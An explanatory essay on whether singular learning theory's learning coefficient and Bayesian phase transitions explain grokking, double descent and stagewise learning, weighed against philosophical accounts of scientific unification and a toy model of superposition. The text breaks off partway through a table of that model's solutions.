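# Does singular learning theory unify grokking, double descent and stagewise learning?

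## Three puzzling learning curves and one proposed theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over roughly two decades. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Engineers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from a single random setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

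In the early 2020s a few researchers, several of them around Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne, began to apply Watanabe's theory to deep learning. They were drawn partly by a formula in which fit to the data trades off against a geometric measure of complexity. As the amount of data grows, the balance can shift so that the learner moves abruptly from one kind of solution to another. Several odd learning curves in deep learning also seem to show abrupt changes. The three considered here are grokking, double descent and stagewise learning, and a formula loose enough to fit all of them may not explain any.

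### The curves

The standard example of grokking is addition modulo a prime p, the arithmetic of a clock with p hours. With p = 97, the full addition table has 9,409 entries. A researcher trains a small network on a random part of the table and keeps the rest for testing. The network soon gets nearly every training sum right, but for a long time it does little better than chance on the test sums. Then, with no new data, test accuracy climbs steeply. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines grokking by the delay between reaching a low training loss and the later jump on held-out data. The horizontal axis of a grokking curve counts training steps.

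Sample-wise double descent has the number of training examples on its horizontal axis, and each point on the curve comes from a separate model. It occurs even in ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose an outcome depends linearly on 100 independent standard normal inputs, the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the noise has variance 0.04. With fewer than 100 examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the usual method picks the shortest. The expected squared error on new inputs, excluding the noise itself, starts at 1, falls to about 0.37 at 80 examples, rises to nearly 4 at 98, and falls to 0.08 at 150. Near 100 examples, there is hardly any freedom in choosing the vector, and fitting the noise forces the coefficients to extreme values. Epoch-wise double descent has training steps on the horizontal axis instead, and model-wise double descent has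 the number of parameters.

Stagewise learning is the most loosely defined of the three terms. For example, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The network had two layers and about 3 million parameters. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. After that, it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. As with grokking, the horizontal axis of the learning curve is training steps.

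In cleaner toy settings, each stage ends with a visible drop in the training loss, and long plateaus separate the drops. The language model's loss curve shows the stages much less clearly. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet compared reading the stages off the loss curve alone to reading tea leaves. Levine calls grokking "a cousin of the staircase, not the same phenomenon", since the staircase is a stepwise fall in training loss, and grokking happens when the training loss can hardly fall any further.

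Grokking and stagewise learning both happen over training time, but the variable in Watanabe's theorems is n, the number of samples a Bayesian learner has seen. Treating n as training time requires an assumption that nobody has proved in general.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around the best setting, like a bowl. Loss here means the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Linear regression, including the hundred-coefficient example, is regular. A singular model violates at least one of these conditions.

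One very small singular model is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the correct output is always zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a point. Large networks also have many places where weights can vary without changing the output. In Levine's example, a weight matrix has a column of zeros, so the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values.

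Some of this slack exists everywhere in parameter space, because certain rescalings of the weights always leave the function unchanged. Murfet sets these aside in the interview as a technicality. The more interesting slack exists only around some solutions, and it means that two solutions in the same network can differ in how many parameters they effectively use.

The learning coefficient λ quantifies this by measuring how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for error shrinks. For the regular loss w², with a single parameter w between −1 and 1, the values of w with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the interval by a factor of 10. The volume, which here is the interval's length, scales as ε to the power 1/2, so λ = 1/2.

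The loss a²b² is, up to a constant, that of the two-weight network above. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with loss at most ε lie near the two axes and cover an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), where logarithms are natural throughout. The exponent is still 1/2, although a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, 5.6% of the square has loss at most ε, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b².

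In general the volume of parameters within ε of the best loss behaves, for small ε, like

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that counts the extra logarithms: 1 for w² and 2 for a²b². In a regular model with d parameters λ = d/2. In a singular one it is at most that and usually less. Murfet offers a shortcut for simple cases: if the loss near a point looks like a sum of D squares, λ is D/2, however many other parameters there are. The shortcut has limits. For the loss w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, a value that no count of squares would give. Hoogland and colleagues make this a reason for using λ in place of the older curvature measures, since the rank of the matrix of second derivatives treats a quartic direction and a perfectly flat one as the same.

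The local learning coefficient (LLC) is this exponent computed inside a small ball around one solution. A solution with a low LLC has many nearby settings that do almost as well, which is what singular learning theorists mean by "simple."

### Free energy

Bayesian statisticians compare models by the probability that each gave to the data before anyone chose parameters, averaging over the prior φ, the distribution that encodes which parameters are plausible at the outset. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the free energy:

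Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the loss of parameter w on the n samples. Low free energy means that the model predicted the data well. Watanabe's central theorem gives its behaviour for large n:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

with w₀ an optimal parameter. The theorem needs the loss to be a real-analytic function of the parameters, and it needs a mild condition on its variance.

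The λ log n term follows from the volume picture. With n samples, a learner can hardly distinguish parameters whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The parameters within 1/n of the best loss occupy a prior volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. In a regular model, the term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty for d parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a textbook formula for choosing between models.

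The same λ controls generalization for a learner that averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected gap between this averaged prediction and the truth, in the units of the loss, is λ/n plus smaller terms, where n is the number of samples. With λ = 10 and 1,000 samples, the gap is about 0.01. Nobody could compute this average for a large network, and a training run produces a single network instead.

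Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large network either, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at a trained solution w\*, run gradient descent with random noise added at every step, and attach a penalty that keeps the wandering parameters close to w\*. The estimate that Hoogland and colleagues use is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*),

with β a small factor, often 1/log n, that softens the pull of the data. If the surroundings are degenerate, the walk keeps finding settings nearly as good as w\*, the average loss stays low, and so does the estimate.

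The reliability of these estimates depends on the network. Murfet reports fairly accurate estimates for networks of up to 100 million parameters that only multiply matrices, where the true values are known. For language models the true values are unknown, and Murfet trusts the changes in an estimate during training more than its level. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports negative estimates at very degenerate points, which is impossible for a true λ, but the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

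### Two phases and a switch

In this literature, a phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. Each phase has its own lowest loss and LLC, and restricting the integral above to that region gives its free energy, Fₙ. The posterior probability of a phase is proportional to exp(−Fₙ), so a free energy gap of 10 between two phases means odds of about 22,000 to 1. At most sample sizes, a single phase therefore has nearly all the probability.

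Take a simple phase U with loss L_U and coefficient λ_U, and a more accurate, more complex phase V, so that L_V < L_U and λ_V > λ_U. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds:

log [P(U)/P(V)] = (λ_V − λ_U) log n − n (L_U − L_V) + lower-order terms.

The complexity advantage of U grows like log n. The accuracy advantage of V grows like n, so it must win in the end. The two balance when

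n / log n = (λ_V − λ_U) / (L_U − L_V).

In *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on AI alignment, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) arrive at this condition. In their case, U is a simple but subtly wrong solution and V is the intended one.

For example, suppose the simple phase has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, and the complex phase fits exactly with λ = 15. The condition becomes n / log n = 5 / 0.01 = 500, which holds near n = 4,167.

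| Samples n | Accuracy advantage of the exact phase, 0.01n | Complexity advantage of the simple phase, 5 log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple phase |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple phase |
| 4,167 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for the exact phase |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | over 10²³ to 1 for the exact phase |

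Nearly all of the change happens within a few hundred samples. This is a Bayesian phase transition, and every application of the theory to learning curves relies on it.

The figure of 4,167 is approximate because it ignores the bounded remainder, which includes the share of prior probability that each phase had to begin with. If those constants differ by 5 in either direction, the switch moves to roughly 3,600 or 4,700. Murfet concedes that the constant was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes used in the Melbourne group's toy-model experiments. The measured loss gap also varies between datasets.

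At the switch, the expected error of Bayesian prediction drops from about 0.01 + 10/4,167, or 0.0124, to 15/4,167, or 0.0036, even though complexity goes up. The error drops at any such switch with n above 3, because the loss gap equals the gap in λ times log n / n, which exceeds the gap in λ times 1/n. Between switches the error falls as λ/n. So to the order that the formula keeps, a chain of such switches can produce plateaus and sudden improvements, but not a stretch where more data makes prediction worse. The middle part of a double-descent curve must therefore come from the terms the formula leaves out, or from a learner that is not Bayesian.

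The switch also doesn't strictly need singularities. A commenter on Carroll's *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the opening post of an online introduction to the theory, sketched a version without algebraic geometry. In it, a function's complexity is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter settings that compute it, and this fixed penalty competes with the loss. The commenter then asked what singular learning theory adds. If the loss in this sketch is multiplied by the sample size n, a simple function still gives way to an accurate one at some n. Singular learning theory adds a penalty that grows as log n, with a coefficient that mathematicians can sometimes calculate and experimenters can estimate. That is a real addition, but a measured switch supports it only if the coefficient helped predict where the switch would occur.

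### Type A and Type B

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which one phase can replace another. The example above is a Type A transition, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. In a Type B transition, the two phases have the same loss, so the term proportional to n cancels. The LLC falls and the lower-order terms rise.

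In a second example, of a Type B transition, both phases fit equally well, but one has λ = 15 and the other has λ = 10. The simpler phase also has a penalty of 40 in the constant term, perhaps because the prior puts very little probability near it. The complex phase is favored at first, and the simpler one overtakes it when 5 log n = 40, at n = e⁸, or about 2,980 samples. Raising the penalty to 50 moves the switch to about 22,000 samples. Researchers rarely know this constant, and increasing it by a quarter multiplies the predicted sample size by more than seven, whereas a change of 5 in the Type A example shifted it by about an eighth. For Type B transitions, the theory therefore predicts the direction of the switch but in most cases gives little indication of when it will happen.

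The distinction matters to whether the three phenomena belong together. Most singular learning theorists describe stagewise learning as a series of Type A transitions, in which the LLC rises as the loss falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC and comparable training loss, which is the Type B pattern.

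Sources within the programme do not quite agree on whether the LLC should rise at a transition. Chen and colleagues write that it should increase in a Bayesian phase transition. Hoogland and colleagues treat a rise as the typical case but add that lower-order terms may also play a role. Because the theory allows both rises and falls, the direction of the change does not by itself count against it.

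Grokking fits even Type B only by analogy. The dataset stays the same throughout training, so n is fixed and the formula always ranks the two solutions the same way. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to identify which solution has the statistical advantage, and leave the timing of the move to the dynamics of the optimiser.

### Who claims what

Stagewise learning attracts the most claims, and the firmest ones. Lee and colleagues write that singular learning theory predicts that degeneracy "gives rise to stagewise development" in neural networks. Others in the same circle are more guarded. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that Bayesian transitions underlie the transitions seen in training, but they say the two need not be connected. Hoogland and colleagues write in their title that degeneracy *drives* development, but in the text they make the milder claim that changes in the LLC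 "coincide" with changes in what the network computes, and they call this "preliminary evidence of a fundamental link".

Murfet is the most explicit about how well each claim is supported. In the interview, Murfet calls the mathematical theory "very solid" and its match with Bayesian transitions in toy models "quite solid", but says the step from there to gradient descent is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". By 2024, Murfet nevertheless thought a year of experiments had made the application to stagewise development much less speculative.

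*You Are What You Eat* falls between these positions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say the link holds only if gradient descent behaves over training steps much as the posterior does over increasing numbers of samples. As a sign that it sometimes does, they cite one experiment in which transformers first approached a generalising solution with a low LLC and later settled on a memorising one with a high LLC. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, which plays no part in their argument.

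The record on grokking is thinner and became firmer only recently. Carroll's 2023 post mentions it only in the title of a cited paper, one of several that connect phase transitions with the formation of circuits inside networks. Carroll does hope for unification, writing that no agreed theory connects all of this and that singular learning theory can serve as "a bedrock for a theory that can tie these concepts together". But Carroll also calls the theory's bearing on modern deep learning "still speculative", and the phase transitions the post promises to demonstrate come from varying the true distribution, not the sample size or training time. In the Murfet interview, the host, Daniel Filan, rather than Murfet, brings up grokking as an example of a sudden change in toy settings.

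The later texts make stronger claims. Lakkapragada (2025) states the ambition in the title, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, and describes the work as an empirical study in toy settings. Levine, a sympathetic outsider, reports that researchers in the programme interpret both grokking and the staircase as transitions between regions of different degeneracy. Cullen and colleagues make the fullest claim, though it is narrower than the word "explain" suggests. They add that earlier work with the LLC never derived the delay that defines grokking.

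Proponents of singular learning theory claim that it explains double descent less often and less clearly than they do for grokking and stagewise learning. Carroll's post does not mention double descent, and neither does Murfet's discussion of phase transitions and generalization. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention it once, in a passage about whether larger models might be easier to interpret, where they suggest that extra capacity may let models converge on simpler shared structure "as in double descent". That remark concerns model size rather than the number of samples, and they give no free-energy calculation for it.

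The explicit attempts to unify double descent and grokking come from outside singular learning theory. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2022) hypothesises that both reflect the different speeds at which a network learns different patterns. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, explain both by a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) instead places the two in different universality classes, which in physics are families of transitions that share the same critical exponents, based on an analytical result for double descent in a linear model.

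This is slightly odd, because sample-wise double descent is the only one of the three phenomena plotted against the theory's own variable, the number of samples. One might have expected the theory's advocates to start there, since they would not need to relate samples to training steps. The hundred-coefficient regression may explain why they did not. It is a regular model with a single solution and λ = 50, so its peak does not come from a switch between phases.

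## What a successful unification would have to show

The free-energy formula has enough adjustable parts to describe many curves. A researcher chooses which regions of parameter space to call phases, often after seeing the curve, and for training runs must also assume that steps can stand in for samples. Whether the resulting description unifies grokking, double descent and stagewise learning depends on what unification is, and philosophers of science have disagreed about that for half a century. Each of their positions suggests a different way to tell whether the three phenomena share an explanation or only a vocabulary.

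### Fewer facts and fewer patterns

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science helps people understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts they have to accept without explanation. Friedman's example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From those laws physicists can derive how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related. Friedman writes that this derivation alone would only replace one brute fact with another. But physicists can also use the same laws to derive how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb and how the planets orbit.

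Facts are hard to count because anyone can join four laws with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman would still count four if the laws are independently acceptable, meaning that there are grounds for believing one that are not grounds for believing the others. The same test applies to learning curves. Suppose singular learning theory needs one assumption to turn training steps into samples for stagewise learning, another about the optimiser for grokking, and a third to produce the peak in double descent. If experimenters have to check each assumption separately, the theory has not reduced the number of unexplained facts, because it replaces three curves with three assumptions and a formula.

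Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, found technical faults in Friedman's way of counting and proposed counting argument patterns instead. A pattern consists of an argument with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a record of which lines follow from which. One line might be "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A must be a gene variant and P a trait. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and is more stringent, meaning it restricts more tightly what can go in the blanks.

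If a pattern of explanation didn't have to be stringent, meaning that it limits what can fill its blanks, the most unifying pattern would be one that fits anything. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) illustrates this by contrasting Newton's mechanics with Aristotle's syllogisms. The blanks in Newton's mechanics take only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities, while those in a syllogism take any name or predicate. Syllogisms fit far more arguments, but those arguments have almost nothing in common.

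As a pattern, the earlier two-phase argument looks roughly like this:

1. A learner can occupy region U or region V, each with its own L and λ.
2. It favors the region with the lower value of nL + λ log n + a constant.
3. As X increases, the favored region changes from U to V.
4. Performance therefore changes abruptly at some value of X.

For a Bayesian learner, X is the sample size n, and line 3 follows from line 2 once the numerical values are filled in. If X can also be the number of training steps or parameters, line 3 needs a separate argument for each. A theory passes the derivation test, which comes from Friedman and Kitcher, if the same argument yields all the phenomena with little added for each case.

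Kitcher also objects to applying a pattern selectively. Someone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars as an explanation can't reject the matching derivation for Venus. Likewise, if a lower LLC explains why some networks move from memorising to generalising, the same pattern has to cover the transformers that moved the other way, toward a memorising solution with a higher LLC. It can if the memorising solution had a lower training loss, but a pattern that covers both directions may fit too many possible outcomes.

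The exclusion test is therefore whether the account rules out outcomes that researchers could have observed, which is Kitcher's stringency applied to results. If we consider only the directions in which loss and λ change, and hold the constants fixed, the account rules out one kind of move. More data cannot move the posterior to a phase with both higher loss and higher λ, because both terms then favor the old phase, and do so more strongly as n grows. More data can move it to a phase with lower loss and either higher or lower λ, or, at small n (below 500 in the earlier two-phase example), to one with higher loss and lower λ.

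Excluding one combination out of four is a weak test, and a numerical prediction is a much stronger one. In the two-phase example, the formula predicts a switch near 4,167 samples. Only a prior favoring the simple phase by an extra factor of about e⁴⁴⁶ could delay the switch to 50,000, so a switch there would have been a clear failure of the prediction.

### Information that carries over

In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), Myrvold proposes that a theory unifies phenomena if it makes them informative about each other. The main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's.

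Seen from Earth, the planets drift across the stars and occasionally reverse direction for a while. Ptolemy explained this by having each planet move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travels along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers had to fit each planet's epicycle separately, and a different speed would have produced several backward loops where they saw one. Copernicus put the Earth in orbit around the Sun, so Mars, Jupiter and Saturn only appear to reverse when the Earth overtakes them. The time between loops follows from how long the planet takes to orbit the Sun. If that is T years, the loops come every T/(T − 1) years. Mars takes 1.88 years and should loop every 2.14 years, while Saturn takes 29.5 years and should loop every 1.04 years.

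The epicycle unified several motions only in name, since each could have been different. Ptolemy noticed that all the epicycles were synchronized with the Sun, but nothing in his system required this. Copernicus's advantage was not that his system had fewer parts, since both full systems used more than thirty circles, as Thomas Kuhn pointed out in a passage Myrvold quotes.

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, works out the effect on belief with two identical records of ten coin flips. If both records report the same ten flips of one fair coin, the probability of this pair of records is 1/1,024. If they report two separate fair coins, it is 1/1,024². The pair favors a shared source by 1,024 to 1, though neither record on its own favors either hypothesis. In general, if the support for a hypothesis h is the logarithm of its probability after the evidence divided by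 its probability before, then

support from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + I(e₁, e₂ | h) − I(e₁, e₂),

where I(e₁, e₂ | h) = log [P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / (P(e₁ | h) P(e₂ | h))], and I(e₁, e₂) is the same quantity without assuming h. The last two terms are the contribution of unification.

A third hypothesis, that there were two coins whose flips happened to agree, fits the records just as well. It gets the same boost of 1,024, but it started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the boost only cancels that difference. Adding an assumption to make a theory fit one more curve similarly lowers the theory's starting probability, unless there was independent reason to expect the assumption.

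Myrvold's account supports the carry-over test, in which we check whether learning about one phenomenon improves predictions about another. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's word "monstrous" for a theory whose parts lend each other no support. Freeborn applies it to networks that have memorised a table of sums, where getting one sum right is no evidence that the network will get the next one right. A theory of learning curves can be monstrous in the same way if learning about one phenomenon doesn't improve its predictions about the others.

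Researchers already know the general shapes of the three curves, and Myrvold notes that facts stop being informative about each other once they are known. A test of unification therefore has to use more detailed quantities than these shapes. For example, researchers could fit a relation between LLC gaps and waiting times using data from stagewise learning, then check whether it predicts the delay in a grokking experiment. The theory might pass this kind of test for one pair of phenomena and fail it for the others.

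Myrvold also argues, more controversially, that a common origin adds nothing to the evidence beyond the mutual information that comes with it. The philosopher Marc Lange had argued that Einstein's light quanta deserved more support than the hypothesis that light behaves as if it were quantized by coincidence. Myrvold replies that the coincidence hypothesis does worse only because it was so improbable to begin with. If he is right, the carry-over test bears most directly on whether to believe singular learning theory, and a missing mechanism is mainly a gap in understanding.

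### Shared mathematics, separate causes

Morrison (2000) argues in *Unifying Scientific Theories* that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other. James Clerk Maxwell brought light and electromagnetism under one theory, but neither he nor the theory's other advocates cited its unifying power as evidence. Maxwell first developed the theory with a mechanical model of the aether, a medium that physicists believed filled space, and later versions did without the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Science*, Morrison holds that explanatory understanding really comes from causal mechanisms. The Maxwell case seems to me a weaker objection to Myrvold than to Friedman and Kitcher, since scientists may have had evidence that they didn't cite.

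The mechanist philosophers Craver and Kaplan proposed that at least some of the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to real components, activities and causal structure in the system, as described in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply a similar standard to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, so matching its outputs is not enough. The LLC can't meet this standard because it is a single number about a neighborhood in parameter space and has no intermediate steps to compare.

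A mechanistic explanation of grokking and one based on singular learning theory can both be true. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations by level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization, and uses the scheme to map research on grokking. One well-known mechanistic finding is that a network trained on clock arithmetic learns to add numbers by composing rotations. This finding concerns the parts of particular trained networks, whereas the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a whole region of parameter space, and its advocates want to use it across training and across tasks. Neither explanation alone accounts for why training takes so long to reach the solution that generalises.

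Interventionists define causes by what would happen if someone changed them. Friedman mentions the barometer, which predicts storms without explaining them. Moving its needle by hand doesn't bring rain. Barnes (1992) argues that Kitcher's theory can't account for why explanation runs in only one direction. Kitcher thinks it can, because the best overall set of patterns derives the length of a shadow from the height of a tower and not the reverse. Whichever of them is right, an LLC estimate that rises whenever a network acquires a new ability could, like the barometer reading, track the change without explaining it.

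In the intervention test, which mechanists and interventionists back, researchers change the proposed common factor and check whether each phenomenon changes as predicted. This is difficult because nobody can adjust λ directly. Researchers can change the architecture, the data or the penalty on large weights, but each of these also affects the optimiser. The hundred-coefficient regression is a rare case where the result is clear. A suitable penalty on large coefficients removes the peak near 100 examples. The penalty acts like a prior and leaves λ at 50, so a change in λ cannot explain why the peak disappears.

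### When the details do not matter

Some respectable explanations do not identify a shared mechanism. *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) describes models that explain because there is an account of why the details that distinguish systems are irrelevant. The standard examples come from physics. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from that temperature. Chemically very different fluids share this exponent, as do some magnets, with magnetization in place of the density difference. Physicists group these fluids and magnets into one universality class, and explain the agreement by showing that their molecular differences become irrelevant at large scales. According to *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, scientists often explain behavior across such a class without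 modeling a common cause or mechanism.

This could favor singular learning theory, because λ is also an exponent that most details don't affect. Near a solution, a theorem from algebraic geometry supplies coordinates u₁, …, u_d, in one or more patches, in which the excess loss is a product of even powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ), up to a factor that never vanishes. The change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a product of powers uⱼ^(hⱼ). Then

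λ = the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),

taken over all the coordinates with kⱼ above zero and all the patches. For the loss w⁴, k = 2 and h = 0, which gives 1/4. For a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, and the tie is why the multiplicity is 2. The prior, as long as it is positive and smooth near the solution, affects only the lower-order terms. Two networks with different architectures and tasks but the same λ therefore pay the same leading penalty for complexity.

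Kitcher gives a more everyday example of explanation by structure. In a party trick, someone winds a telephone cord around a pair of scissors, and a victim who misses an unobvious twist at the start can struggle for hours to untangle it. A list of the victim's moves would explain little, but the topology of the cord explains why every attempt without that twist fails. The geometry of a loss landscape might similarly explain a learning curve without anyone tracing the gradient steps.

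But someone has to show that the details are irrelevant. Watanabe's theorem does this only for Bayesian learning at large n, and some details clearly matter for grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar report in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that researchers have induced grokking on other kinds of data by greatly inflating the initial weights. A universality explanation would have to show how the initial scale acts through λ, or why it affects only the length of the delay. It also suggests a reverse intervention test, in which changing the supposedly irrelevant details should leave the pattern unchanged.

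Some philosophers doubt that these explanations are a separate kind. In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), Lange argues that the account risks becoming just an appeal to common features. In *Universality caused* (2019), Sullivan rejects the reasons for calling the physics examples non-causal. Whether or not they are right, a shared λ would have to predict shared behavior in learning curves.

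### A unified theory from prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that explaining grokking or double descent for its own sake is worth much. They note that appropriate regularization usually removes double descent, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes later work that reports grokking in large-scale language-model pretraining, where generalization often comes well after the training loss has converged. This weakens the claim that grokking is absent in practice, although a converged loss is a looser condition than near-perfect training accuracy.

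To show how easy it is to construct a joint explanation, Jeffares and van der Schaar made one. They rounded their networks' parameters to whole numbers, counted the primes, and found that the count tracked test performance in both a double-descent experiment and a grokking experiment. The count rises simply because small weights round to 0 or 1, which are not prime, and the weights in the grokking run grow late in training. In the double-descent experiment, the number of parameters also grows.

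No argument leads from primes to accuracy, and a simple intervention refutes the theory. Take a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise, and multiply the weights and bias going into a unit by 1,000 while dividing the weights coming out of it by 1,000. The number of primes changes, but the network computes exactly the same function. The learning coefficient also stays the same, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter the exponent that describes how a volume scales. This test is easy to pass, though. A plot in which the LLC bends at the same step as test accuracy is no better evidence than the prime-number plot unless a derivation or an intervention supports it.

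Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers should keep studying these phenomena, because odd cases can test and improve broad theories. Double descent led researchers to reconsider the bias-variance trade-off, the textbook principle that error first falls and then rises as models become more complex. Studying grokking led one group to discover numerical instabilities in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable alternative.

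Singular learning theory is broad in this sense, since Watanabe did not devise it to fit these curves, but individual applications of it can still be ad hoc. Jeffares and van der Schaar take up Karl Popper's complaint about patches that make a theory agree with experiment again but have no testable consequences of their own. The assumption that training steps play the role of samples would be such a patch if researchers used it only for the training runs where it works.

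## Learning stages in a toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues examined whether training steps can play the role of data samples in a network with only 18 parameters. They could write its loss as an explicit formula, find its main solutions by algebra, and sample from its Bayesian posterior. This let them study how the same network changes as the number of data samples n grows and as gradient descent proceeds.

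### Six inputs in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy model to study it in 2022, and Chen and colleagues used a version in which only one feature is active at a time. Each input is a list of six numbers. A random one of them has a value u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the other five are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

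f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

Each column Wᵢ of W is an arrow in the plane that represents input i. If input i has the value u, output j is ReLU(u Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), where the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the product of the arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four inputs perfectly, because neighboring arrows have a dot product of 0 and opposite arrows have a dot product of −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The other two inputs have arrows of length zero and negative biases, so their outputs are always zero. Each is active one time in six, and the average error when it is active is 1/3, so the loss is 2 × 1/6 × 1/3, or 0.111.

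A regular hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, although it reconstructs none of the inputs perfectly. Its arrows have length 1.32 and are only 60 degrees apart, so an active input also pushes up the outputs of its two neighbors. Biases of −0.62 cancel this interference until u exceeds 0.71, but they also keep the input's own output at zero until u exceeds 0.35.

Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent slows down or stops. They catalogued 18 families for six inputs, all based on a square, a pentagon or a hexagon, but did not claim that the list is complete. They label each family by its number of corners. A plus sign marks a missing input for which the network outputs a constant 1/12, the average value of that input, instead of zero. A minus sign marks a corner of the square whose bias is so negative that its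 output never rises above zero.

### What the coefficients count

Murfet's shortcut works for the pentagons and the hexagon, so their LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves the 6-gon with 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the missing input's arrow and bias, three numbers in all, can also vary somewhat without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. In the 5⁺-gon, that arrow must have length zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12, so λ is 8.5 again.

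Chen and colleagues point out that in these simple cases, the free-energy formula can be derived with simpler techniques than Watanabe's. A correct prediction about pentagons and hexagons therefore supports counting effective parameters but hardly tests the algebraic geometry.

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, but it is not analytic at the squares, because its curvature there depends on the direction of approach. With four inputs, the calculated λ of the square is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the direction. With six inputs, Chen and colleagues had no theoretical λ values for the squares and estimated them by sampling.

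| Solution | Inputs reconstructed | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 3 | 0.153 | unknown | 4.1 |
| 4⁺ | 4 | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

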